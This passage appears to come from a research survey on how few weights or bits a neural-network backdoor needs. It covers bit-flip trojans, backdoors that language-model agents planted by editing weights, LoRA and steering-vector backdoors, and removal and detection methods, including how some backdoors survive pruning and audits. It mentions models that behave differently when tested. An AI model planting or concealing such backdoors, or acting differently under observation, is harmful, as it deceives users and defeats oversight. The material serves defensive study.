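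Their smallest edit flipped ten of the 2.2 million bits in a ResNet-20, a much smaller network despite its name. The attack success rate was 94.62%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.78% to 91.24%. They flipped these bits on a real memory chip, whereas earlier work had only simulated the flips.

The memory chip determined much of the attack's design. Tol and colleagues examined 128 megabytes of memory and found that only 0.036% of the cells could flip. Assuming about 34 such cells in each 4,096-byte page, they estimated that they could almost always find a page where one required bit could flip, but that the chance fell to 3% for two required bits and 0.003% for three. The Targeted Bit Trojan changes only the last layer, which in these small networks fits into one page. When the researchers kept only the single flip that the chip allowed, the Trojan's attack success rate in the ResNet-20 dropped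 from 95.43% to 4.81%. They therefore spread their own flips over the whole network, with at most one in each page.

On ImageNet, their method needed far more flips. In a ResNet-50, 1,475 flips gave an attack success rate of 90.32% and cut clean accuracy from 76.13% to 69.33%. The counts of 84, 12 and 10 are therefore hard to compare, especially since the ten flips had to lie in different memory pages and were in a network with one fortieth as many bits as the ResNet-18.

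In 2025, two studies by overlapping teams reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, introduced OneFlip, which works on networks with full 32-bit weights. They tested it on four image datasets, with networks that included a vision transformer, an image network built from the attention layers used in language models. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, with an average loss of clean accuracy of 0.06%. Li, Luo and Zeng (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, did the same for quantized networks, whose weights are coarser numbers such as 8-bit integers. Their method, SOLEFLIP, had an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

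### Why one bit can be enough

A 32-bit weight consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values,

weight = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

Flipping a fraction bit changes the weight by less than a factor of two, which is too little to create a backdoor. Flipping the highest exponent bit usually makes the weight so large that the network stops working. Flipping any other exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by a factor in between.

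Li and colleagues give an example from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in which flipping one bit changes the exponent of a last-layer weight from 123 to 127. This multiplies the weight by 16, from 0.107 to 1.707. Clean accuracy falls from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the attack success rate is 100%.

The backdoor needs both the enlarged weight of 1.707 and an input that excites the neuron behind it. If that neuron normally outputs about 0.5, the weight contributes 0.05 to the target class's score before the flip and 0.85 after it, which would change few answers. If a trigger drives the neuron's output up to 10, the weight contributes 1.07 before the flip and 17.07 after it, enough to beat almost any other class.

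OneFlip selects the weight first and then fits the trigger to it. Earlier methods often started with the trigger, but Li and colleagues point out that a trigger chosen in advance may fail to activate the altered weight.

Flipping one of the top two bits of an 8-bit integer weight shifts it by 128 or 64 of the 256 available steps. This can turn a small weight into one of the largest in its layer, but it can't produce an extremely large one because an integer has no exponent.

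OneFlip can create many backdoors from one clean network, each by flipping a different bit, so the method does not depend on a single unusual weight. But the published averages cover only edits that passed a screening test on a small batch of images. Flipping a bit at random would almost certainly not create a useful backdoor.

As in the experiments of Warnecke and colleagues, the fitted trigger can hold far more information than the edit. The 10 × 10 pixel patch that Tol and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 can hold 2,400 bits, while specifying which ten bits of the ResNet-20 to flip takes only about 190. The bit-flip results therefore don't show how small an edit can be when the attacker has to use a given trigger.

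### Edits written by language models

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues fixed every trigger in advance and had five language models edit the networks, working from the weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor. The language models could not run the network, see examples from its task or compute how the error depends on each weight. The researchers tested each network after the edit and gave the language models no feedback.

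OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the six-weight edit to a digit classifier that left clean accuracy at 94.99%. It also backdoored two larger networks. One was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where a white patch of 4 × 4 pixels was meant to trigger the answer "airplane". Astra changed 83,407 weights, 0.75% of the total, which raised the attack success rate from 1.29% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.96% to 90.53%.

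The third network was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion weights that the researchers had first trained to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer "Sports" when an article ended with the word "flag". Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. The attack success rate rose from 0.94% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Edits of 352,228 and 564,740 weights in two other versions of the model also reached 100% attack success.

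The rates before editing show what the trigger does by itself. A white patch or the word "flag" almost never misled the clean networks, so the changed weights must account for nearly all of the effect. This comparison matters even more for the bit-flip methods, because their fitted triggers might already fool the clean network fairly often.

All five editors succeeded with the digit classifier and four with the ResNet-18, but only Astra succeeded with Qwen. The other four left Qwen's attack success rate between 0.88% and 3.45%. Tencent's Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights and reached 0.99%. Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also damaged the model, lowering its clean accuracy to 80.73% and 75.52% respectively.

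DeepSeek's edit to the ResNet-18 changed 29,769 weights, the fewest of the four edits that worked. But it lowered clean accuracy to 69.47% and made the network misclassify 24.41% of ordinary images from other classes as airplanes. Astra's edit changed almost three times as many weights and did far less damage. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how noticeable the backdoor will be.

None of these numbers is a minimum. The editors had to produce a working backdoor without testing it, so they had little chance to remove unnecessary changes. OneFlip needed to change only one bit in a network of the same type, but it used a fitted trigger. The smallest edit that makes a ResNet-18 respond to a plain white patch is somewhere between one bit and 29,769 weights, and these experiments don't narrow that range.

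Wang and colleagues add that their results describe the edited networks they received, not the chance that a new request would succeed. They also did not establish how the edits work. In the Qwen tests, the word "flag" always came at the end of the article. In its notes, another editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested using that position as a clue. An edit that relied on position might fail if the word appeared in the middle of an article, so the trigger could be narrower than the word alone.

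### One neuron, or a whole matrix

Before language models wrote such edits, human researchers had inserted backdoors by adapting knowledge editing, a way to change facts stored in a language model. They find a weight matrix that helps the model retrieve a fact and add a calculated change, often of rank one, to that matrix. The model then gives a different answer about the same subject. Zeng and colleagues describe BadEdit, a 2024 method, as treating backdoor insertion as a case of knowledge editing, with the trigger in place of the subject and the attacker's output in place of the fact. They also mention a public demonstration in which a rank-one edit made the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J repeat one particular falsehood. The edited model kept its normal scores on standard tests.

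Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, point out that in BadEdit and similar methods, people choose the layer, prepare the background statistics and work out the formula for the change. They gave the whole job to a language model, DeepSeek Flash. Unlike the editors in Wang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek Flash could run the network it was editing, within a budget, and revise its work. It had no training tools and no hints about where to edit.

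The task was to plant a backdoor in models that classify reviews as positive or negative. A backdoored model had to label positive reviews as negative when the symbol § stood alone directly after the word "Sentiment:". It had to ignore close variants of this trigger, such as a double §§, a § followed by a full stop, or a § inside the review. Over 18 sessions with three language models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, the attack success rate averaged 99.2%. It averaged 97.6% on a type of review that the editor had not used. Clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.29 points.

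The editor needed several attempts to make the trigger exact. Its first versions worked on 67–90% of positive reviews, but they raised the error rate by 25 to 55 points in the worst control condition. After an average of 3.8 revisions, the increase was below four points. The editor measured how the network responded to the near misses and adjusted the change to cancel those responses. It mostly kept to the same kind of edit, so the extra precision did not require a larger part of the network. Precision did depend on the data, since edits fitted to short business reviews raised the worst error rate by about 9 to 10 points when tested on longer film reviews.

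In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor changed a whole matrix. In one of these, on SmolLM3-3B, it altered 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million weights and reached an attack success rate of 100%. Together, the changes amounted to only 0.54% of the matrix's overall magnitude. In the remaining session, on Llama-3.2-1B, the editor rewrote a single neuron in the last block. This changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model, and reached attack success rates of 99.8% on film reviews and 100% on business reviews. Accuracy on clean reviews did not change.

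The matrix edit changes more than 3,600 times as many weights as the one-neuron edit, but the two contain similar amounts of information. The matrix has 2,048 rows and 11,008 columns, and the edit has rank one, so 2,048 + 11,008 = 13,056 numbers are enough to specify it. That is about twice as many as the 6,144 for the neuron.

### Seven neurons in an agent

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed a method for planting a backdoor that makes a language model write a fixed command. They named it Lazarus because it revives dormant neurons. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, discovered the basic idea while working as a coding agent. The targets were also agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results.

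Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The trigger was the string "yml", which occurs naturally in many programming tasks. They fitted the edit to 23 recorded sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The edited model then predicted the complete command in 98.8% of 1,009 new sessions with the trigger, and in none of 2,169 without it. Fitting the edit to 2,405 sessions instead raised the rate only to 99.7%, but kept the model's ordinary predictions much closer to the original model's.

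The result was weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, where six neurons gave an attack success rate of 51% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393. The method uses about one neuron for each token of the command, so this model probably used fewer neurons because it splits the command into fewer tokens. The large gain from more data, with an edit of the same size, suggests that the right weights were harder to find in this model.

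A backdoor can have a high attack success rate and still damage the model's ordinary predictions. Zeng and colleagues first calculated the new weights from a formula, then refined them by briefly training only the edited neurons. For the "yml" trigger, the unrefined version changed the model's ordinary predictions more than 1,000 times as much as the refined one, measured by the average divergence between predictions before and after the edit.

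The refined edits to the 27B model were also tested on clean tasks. With the trigger in the text the agent reads while working, the share of problems solved from a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 61.7% to 60.4%. On a set of 88 computer tasks, the clean model completed 41 and the edited one 37. Each task was attempted only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance.

These success rates come from recorded sessions, in which the model predicts what to write next but does not act. Zeng and colleagues say that tests with freely acting agents are still needed to show that the whole attack works. The experiments do show that a few neurons in the last layer can make a large language model choose a fixed sequence of words when a given string has appeared earlier.

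### The edits on one scale

"Six weights", "seven neurons" and "one bit" are similar counts in different units. Description length puts them on a common scale. Specifying which six of 235,000 weights changed takes about 98 bits, and giving their new values takes 6 × 32 = 192 bits, for a total of about 290 bits.

A bit flip can be described by its location alone, since a bit has only one other value. A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, or 358 million bits at 32 bits per weight. Specifying one of those bits takes about 28 bits of information, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million. In the 8-bit version of the network, it takes about 26.

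At 32 bits each, the estimated 86,000 weights in the seven-neuron edit take about 2.8 million bits to describe, nearly 10,000 times as many as the six-weight edit.

| Study and network | Change | Bits to describe it | Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumford and Scheirer, ResNet-50 | about 94 weights per attempt | – | attacker's face | at least 40%, for 15% of pairs | within 1.5 points |
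| Hong and colleagues, several image networks | 3–10% of neurons per fully connected layer, plus filters | – | fixed or fitted | at least 96% | down about 3 points at most |
| *TBT*, ResNet-18 | 84 bits | 1,800 | fitted | 92% | 93.1% → 82.9% in a rerun with 95 bits |
| Chen et al., ResNet-18 | 12 bits | 290 | fitted | over 94% | – |
| Tol and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 10 bits | 190 | fitted | 94.6% | 91.8% → 91.2% |
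| Tol and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 1,475 bits | 27,000 | fitted | 90.3% | 76.1% → 69.3% |
| OneFlip, Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 1 bit | 28 | fitted | 100% | 86.43% → 86.40% |
| SOLEFLIP, Li and colleagues, several quantized networks | 1 bit | 26 for a ResNet-18 | fitted | 98.9% on average | unchanged on average |
| Wang and colleagues, digit classifier | 6 weights | 290 | fixed patch | 100% | unchanged at 95.0% |
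| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 83,407 weights | 3.4 million | fixed patch | 100% | 92.0% → 90.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 119,300 weights | 5.4 million | fixed word | 100% | 94.8% → 94.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, SmolLM3-3B | 22.47 million weights, rank one | 420,000 | fixed symbol | 100% | up 0.3 points (mean of all 18 edits) |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 1 neuron (6,144 weights) | 200,000 | fixed symbol | 99.8% | unchanged |
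| Zeng and colleagues, Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 neurons (about 86,000 weights) | 2.8 million | fixed string | 98.8% | – |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | 6 neurons | 2–3 million | fixed string | 51–83.7% | 61.7% → 60.4% (mathematics) |

The description lengths are upper limits. They assume 32 bits for each new weight and leave out the trigger. Edits to language models look large by this measure partly because the researchers replaced all of a neuron's thousands of weights, whether or not each one mattered. All the edits under 100,000 bits are in image networks, and among these only the six-weight edit has a trigger fixed in advance.

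### Small edits and ordinary training

Most of these numbers come from cases where a person or an AI model deliberately kept the edit small or could make only limited edits. One working example refutes the claim that every backdoor requires many changed weights, but it doesn't indicate how large a backdoor will be if nobody tries to keep it small.

The backdoors were also simple. Their triggers were a face, a patch, a word, a symbol or a fixed string, and their outputs were a single class or one short command. None had to recognise a situation that people could describe in many different ways, or adapt a plan to it. The experiments therefore don't show how small an edit could create a backdoor that does either.

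Tol and colleagues' experiments with the ResNet-18 suggest that ordinary training can change far more bits than a backdoor needs. They trained the network on clean and triggered images with no limit on what could change, which gave an attack success rate of 99.88%. This training flipped 1,493,301 bits, about 15,000 times as many as the 99 flipped by their own method.

To test whether many of those changes were incidental, the researchers returned some of the weights to their clean values, starting with the ones that seemed to affect the result least. Restoring 1% of the weights lowered the attack success rate to 76.11%, and restoring half lowered it to 34.15%. Training had spread the backdoor over much of the network, even though 99 well-chosen flips could produce one almost as reliably.

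## Whether backdoors learned in training are as small

Nothing in gradient descent, the usual training procedure, restricts changes to a few weights. Wang and colleagues also created the "flag" backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B this way, by fine-tuning the model on altered news articles. Fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the weights, while GPT-6 Astra's direct edit changed only 0.02%, yet both gave an attack success rate of 100%.

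But fine-tuning the same model on unaltered articles, without a backdoor, also changed more than 99.99% of its weights. Training changes nearly every weight regardless of what the model learns, so the edit size of a trained-in backdoor is almost no indication of its mechanism size.

### Removing parts to find the mechanism

To estimate how much of a trained network a backdoor uses, researchers switch off some neurons or reset some weights, then test the network on inputs with and without the trigger. If the attack succeeds less often and performance on ordinary inputs stays the same, the backdoor needed those neurons or weights.

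The check on ordinary performance is essential because removing neurons can eliminate a backdoor by breaking the whole model. This happened in a failed version of the search described in *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Removing only 0.10% of a language model's neurons brought the backdoor's success rate to zero, but it also cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to zero.

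A part can be necessary for a backdoor without being sufficient to produce it. Suppose the signal from a trigger has to pass through a chain of fifty neurons. Removing any one neuron breaks the backdoor, but no single neuron could produce the behaviour alone. Now suppose the digit classifier has two copies of the nine-pixel neuron, each strong enough to force the answer "0". Removing either copy leaves the backdoor working, so neither is necessary, although each is sufficient. To test for sufficiency, researchers keep the suspected part and switch off everything else.

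### Pruning dormant neurons

Researchers initially hoped that backdoors learned in training would sit in neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a backdoored face recognition network in which some neurons of the last convolutional layer responded to triggered images but barely to clean ones. Removing the neurons that were dormant on clean inputs cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0%. The same pruning cut it from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign classifier. In all three networks, the rate dropped sharply once pruning passed a certain point.

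In 2021, Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang proposed Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a different way to choose which neurons to prune. They slightly altered neurons' weights in the way that most harmed the network's performance, and found that backdoored networks then tended to give the attacker's target answer even on clean images. With about 1% of the clean training data, they removed the backdoors they tested by pruning the neurons most sensitive to these changes.

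*Fine-Pruning* warned that attackers could adapt to the defence, and some later backdoors withstood it. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) examines a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. Its attack success rate on ImageNet stayed above 95% after 60% of the neurons were removed, while that of an older type of backdoor fell below 10%. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) reports that with ten triggers for each target class, pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs before it damaged the backdoors.

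The backdoors that survived pruning may still have been small. Pruning by activity removes the least active neurons first, so a backdoor in a few highly active neurons would survive until late in the process. Hong and colleagues' hand-made backdoors survived such pruning for this reason. A better test of size must identify the neurons that a particular backdoor uses, however active they are on other inputs.

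### SafeSeek's search for backdoor circuits

Yu and colleagues ran such a search on two eight-billion-parameter language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them altered, to create three backdoors. In the first, a nonsense phrase made the model refuse a harmless request. In the second, the letters "cf" made it comply with harmful requests. In the third, the model misclassified news articles that had been rewritten as poetry.

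Yu and colleagues then gave every neuron an on/off switch and used gradient descent to set the switches. They counted every output of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers. To test which neurons were necessary for the backdoor, they optimized one set of switches to turn off as few neurons as possible while making the network answer normally with or without the trigger. To test which were sufficient, they optimized a second set to keep as few neurons as possible while the network still showed the backdoor behaviour on triggered inputs only.

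| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success rate, familiar type of input | Attack success rate, new type of input | Size of a circuit that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama, misclassification | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 6.8% |
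| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen, misclassification | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 1.2% |

After losing 0.42% of its neurons, Llama kept just over 99% of its performance on average across three general tests. Its score on one of them, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.2%. On ordinary prompts like those in the fine-tuning data, the similarity between its answers and the reference answers also fell, from 80.2 to 72.1 on a scale of 100.

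Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 ordinary neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 0.42% of those alone would be about 1,900 neurons. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model of similar size by editing only seven. The comparison is rough, because the backdoors differ and the search may not have found the smallest possible set. Still, 0.42% is well below the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata counted as not yet understood in a larger Qwen model. An explanation with gaps of that size could miss all the neurons whose removal disables this backdoor.

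The circuits that work alone are between 4 and 64 times as large as the sets whose removal disables the backdoor. In Llama's refusal backdoor, the two sets also contain largely different neurons. The circuit that works alone contains 1.7% of all neurons, and its overlap with the network left after removal is 1.70% of all neurons, so the cleaned model still has nearly all of the circuit. Even allowing for rounding, at least 85% of the removed neurons must lie outside the circuit. Yu and colleagues interpret the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but it is small only as a share of the whole model.

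Removing some neurons disables a backdoor that other neurons can produce without them. One possible reason is that the rest of the full network favours the normal answer and the removed neurons were needed to outweigh it, whereas an isolated circuit has less to outweigh. Another is that the search may partly create the circuit it finds, since choosing which of a million or so neurons to keep is itself a form of training. The isolated circuits for harmful compliance had an attack success rate of 100%, higher than the full models they came from. The removal results are good evidence that these backdoors depend on a small part of the network, but they do not establish that the whole mechanism is small.

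The measured size of a backdoor also depends on the unit of measurement. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. When Yu and colleagues could remove only whole heads, they needed to remove 3.61% of Llama's heads to bring the refusal backdoor down to 6.6%. A head contains many neurons, and much of what it does may be unrelated to the trigger.

### Backdoors of low rank

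Yu and colleagues planted their backdoors with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix *W* fixed and learns two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model uses

*W* + *BA*.

The rank of the change is at most the width of *B*, which was 16 in these experiments. A low-rank change can still alter almost every weight. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training the "flag" backdoor with LoRA changed 96.66% of Qwen's weights.

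Low-rank training can often plant a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that altered training data reliably plants backdoors in LoRA adapters, the small files that contain only *B* and *A*. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. In the four-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B, their attack success rate was 100% with a rank-8 adapter and 96.88% when they trained all the weights. A clean model gave the target answer on 25% of inputs with the trigger, because that answer, one of four categories, was correct about that often.

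A length trigger can need little extra capacity because a language model already tracks where each word stands in the text. Wen and colleagues showed this with inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to reach the trigger length of 90. When they tripled the distance between token positions without changing the text, the share of inputs that produced the target answer rose from 24.2% to 100%. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had no effect. Information about length faded somewhat in the later layers of a clean model but stayed fully readable up to the last layer of the backdoored model, so fine-tuning seems to have preserved an existing signal.

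The attack also worked in Gemma-3 models of 270 million, one billion, four billion and 12 billion parameters, with a success rate close to 100% each time. A version of the backdoor mechanism therefore fits into the smallest model alongside the ordinary task, and the largest model has about 44 times as many parameters. But Wen and colleagues did not measure how much of each model the backdoor used, and a larger model may use more parameters for it.

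They also found that 90 altered training examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91.43%. The figure of 90 is the amount of data an attacker has to alter, not the size of the backdoor, since 90 examples can still lead training to change nearly every weight in the model.

The smallest learned change was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained one to make the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector in one layer, at the last token before the answer, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Accuracy on new examples of the same kind was still close to 100%.

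Their explanation for how a constant addition can produce a conditional behaviour relies on attention. An attention head gives each earlier word a score, *q* · *k*, which measures how well a query *q* from the current position matches a key *k* from that word. The higher the score, the more information the head copies from the word. If the steering vector shifts the query by *d*, the score becomes

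(*q* + *d*) · *k* = *q* · *k* + *d* · *k*.

The extra term *d* · *k* can be large for the trigger and close to zero for other words. The head then copies information from the trigger when it is present, and that information may already favour risk. The researchers found preliminary evidence for this when they replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the unmodified model, and the backdoor stopped working. On this account, the backdoor adds a vector of only a few thousand numbers and relies mostly on the original attention layers to find the trigger and copy its information.

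After the vector was trained, the model did worse than before on a test of whether it could report having a backdoor. A model trained with LoRA also failed this test, so the failure does not show that a single vector is too small.

Some triggers do seem hard to learn at low rank. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which studies image generators, argues that low-rank changes favour smooth, broad shifts in behaviour. A backdoor that draws a car for "a car" but a cat for "a cool car" needs a sharp difference between two very similar prompts. Training adapters of rank 4 to 16 directly on such pairs was unstable and gave erratic results. Low rank may therefore limit how precise a trigger can be, even when it does not prevent a backdoor.

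### Spread and duplicated mechanisms

A backdoor can leave a clear trace in a few weights without depending on those weights to work. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. When a question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar then tried to identify the phrase from the weights alone.

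The method takes the difference Δ*W* between the fine-tuned and original weights in some early layers. For each vocabulary token, it computes the length of Δ*W* · *x*, where *x* is the token's internal representation. This length measures how strongly the weight change acts on the token. Many tokens score highly in any fine-tuned model, so the method compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger.

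Khilar then restored the original value of every weight that the method had read, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method reads only every other layer of the first nine, so other early layers may still have detected the trigger. Wider resets suggested that the mechanism lay in roughly the first eight layers, with some duplication. Resetting four neighbouring layers never disabled the backdoor. To disable it by resetting layers in order from the first, Khilar had to reset 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. In another model, training had already destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still stood out in the weights.

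A much smaller change did disable most of the backdoors. Khilar edited the first six layers, making a rank-one change to each matrix, so that they no longer responded to the direction representing the identified token. Across 17 models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 14%, compared with 65% when the edit targeted a random token. In a separate comparison of six models, deleting the token from the prompt worked slightly better than the edit, with a success rate of 5% rather than 10%. The edit may therefore work mainly by preventing the trigger from reaching the rest of the backdoor mechanism, which remains intact.

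Backdoors from pretraining, the long first phase of a language model's training, also combine a narrow passage with a wider mechanism. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French models, included three-word Latin phrases in the training data as triggers. These make the models continue an English text in French or German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of these models. In the version with eight billion parameters, early attention heads combine the words of the trigger for French at its last token. The signal then travels through the middle layers, and the neurons of the last layer turn it into French words. Most of this mechanism also serves ordinary language use. Disrupting the whole signal at the trigger's last token can stop the switch to French, but it can also damage normal abilities.

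To intervene more precisely, Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing selected features in a middle layer reduced the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and in German from 92% to zero. Other features identified triggered texts perfectly, but removing them made no difference, so a component can respond only to the trigger without influencing the backdoor.

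Studies of attention heads also find that backdoors are partly concentrated in a few heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention focused strongly on the trigger, but their attention looked normal on clean text. This is only a correlation, but *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. Making a single important head spread its attention evenly over all words lowered the attack success rate by between 38.2% and 60.2%. One head can therefore matter a great deal, although the backdoor often still works when that head is disrupted.

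The third premise depends at least as much on how many neurons a trigger circuit shares with the network's ordinary functions as on the circuit's size. A circuit of thousands of neurons would be hard to overlook if all of them were new, but not if most of them already process French or track positions in a text.

### From planted backdoors to unplanned dispositions

Some of the conditional behaviours that most worry safety researchers are unplanned. A model might, for example, learn during ordinary training to behave differently when it appears to be under test. Planted backdoors may be more compact than these behaviours, because their training data repeat one trigger and one response many times. An unplanned behaviour could have many loosely related triggers and a response that varies with the situation. Antoun and colleagues caution that more diffuse behaviours may take different routes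 through a model than their Latin phrases do.

The poetry trigger in Yu and colleagues' experiments is somewhat abstract, because it is a style that can occur in any wording. Removing 0.08% of neurons almost disabled the backdoor in Qwen, but removing 0.14% in Llama left an attack success rate of 30.1% on a new set of news articles. An abstract trigger does not always need a larger mechanism, but a search based on one set of examples may miss parts of the mechanism that matter on others.

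Yu and colleagues also applied their method to the refusal of harmful requests, a broad behaviour that developers train on purpose. Removing 3.03% of Llama's attention heads and 0.79% of its neurons raised the success rate of such requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. The model's score on the knowledge test fell by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 when they removed the refusal backdoor. So even a broad behaviour can depend on a small part of a network, although this part seems harder to separate from general abilities.

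In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a model to imitate the outputs of a sycophantic model, one that agreed with users' false claims. Madl excluded the words that signalled agreement or correction from this training, but the second model still acquired about 63% of the effect. Four kinds of audit missed the sycophancy in two families of models. A preference for a single word was easier to detect because it raised the probability of that word.

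Madl traced the sycophancy to the body of the network, meaning all the weights except those that turn its final state into words. That is nearly the whole model, so the result gives little evidence of how compact the disposition was. The sycophancy was also only partly unplanned, since Madl had deliberately made the first model sycophantic.

Even a compact disposition could be hard to find without examples of the situations that set it off. Yu and colleagues needed triggered inputs to train their switches. Antoun and colleagues trained some of their sparse autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, and these still found features that could switch the model into French or German. But the researchers needed to compare texts with and without the Latin trigger phrases to identify the route from the trigger to the switch.

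## What pruning and lottery tickets show about redundancy

The second premise of the argument is that a component with a role has no room for another function. "Room" can mean at least three things, and pruning measures only one of them. Many networks work nearly as well after researchers remove half of their weights or more, which seems to contradict the premise and leave plenty of room for a backdoor.

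### Three kinds of room

A network can have one of redundancy, free storage and spare capacity but lack another. Redundancy is the part of a network that researchers can remove with little measured loss of performance. Free storage is how much more information the weights could hold. Spare capacity is room to add a function, such as a trigger circuit, without noticeably damaging existing ones.

Suppose two neurons in a late layer of a digit classifier are exact duplicates, with the same incoming and outgoing weights. Deleting one and doubling the outgoing weights of the other leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. One neuron is redundant, even though both are active whenever their feature is present. The spare neuron may still be useless for a particular backdoor. If the earlier layers discard the corners of the image, no information about a white patch in a corner reaches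 this layer, and no choice of weights would let the neuron detect it.

Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer detects the upright stroke of a "1", and the network cannot recognise that digit without it, so the neuron is not redundant. The neuron also has nine weights for the pixels in one corner. These pixels are black in ordinary digits, so the weights can take any value without changing the neuron's response to those digits. If the weights are large and positive, a white patch in the corner strongly activates the neuron, and the network classifies the image as a "1". The network then has a backdoor even though it has no redundant neurons.

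The nine corner weights are redundant, since setting them to zero changes nothing on ordinary digits. Pruning single weights would therefore reveal spare capacity in this network that pruning whole neurons would not.

Even weights that matter can store extra data. Overwriting the last eight fraction bits of a 32-bit weight changes it by at most about 0.003%. A neuron with 785 weights (counting its constant) could therefore store 6,280 bits, or 785 characters of text, with almost no effect on its output. But nothing in the network would read the text, so storing it would not give the network a new function.

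### Pruning and winning tickets

To prune a network, researchers give every weight a score for importance, set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, usually train the remaining ones further, and test the result. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. The simplest score is the weight's absolute size. LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed a more careful one in 1989, which estimates how much the network's error would rise if the weight *w* became zero:

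increase in error ≈ ½*Hw*²

*H* measures how sharply the error curves as the weight changes. The formula ignores the slope of the error because training has brought that slope close to zero. A weight of 0.1 with *H* = 100 has a score of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with *H* = 0.1 has a score of 0.05, so the larger weight is better to remove.

The formula scores each weight separately, so it can rate two weights as dispensable when the network could lose either but not both. It also averages the error over a collection of inputs, so a weight that affects the answer only on inputs outside that collection gets a score of zero.

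In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked whether the small network left after pruning could be trained from the start. They trained a randomly initialised network, set its smallest weights to zero, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained the network again. In their main experiments they repeated this cycle many times, typically removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each round.

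The digit classifier in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" began with 266,000 weights. Pruning initially raised its accuracy, which was more than 0.3 percentage points above the original with 13.5% of the weights left. Accuracy returned to the original level with 3.6% left, or about 9,600 weights. Three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 photographs stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of their weights remained.

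Frankle and Carbin called these subnetworks winning tickets because their starting values mattered too. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the digit classifier fell below its original accuracy once only 21.1% of its weights were left. With the winning ticket's own starting values, that didn't happen until 2.9% were left.

These experiments show that about 9,600 weights are enough for the task, but not that the other 256,000 were unused in the original trained network. The small network was trained without those weights, and retraining can adjust the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones.

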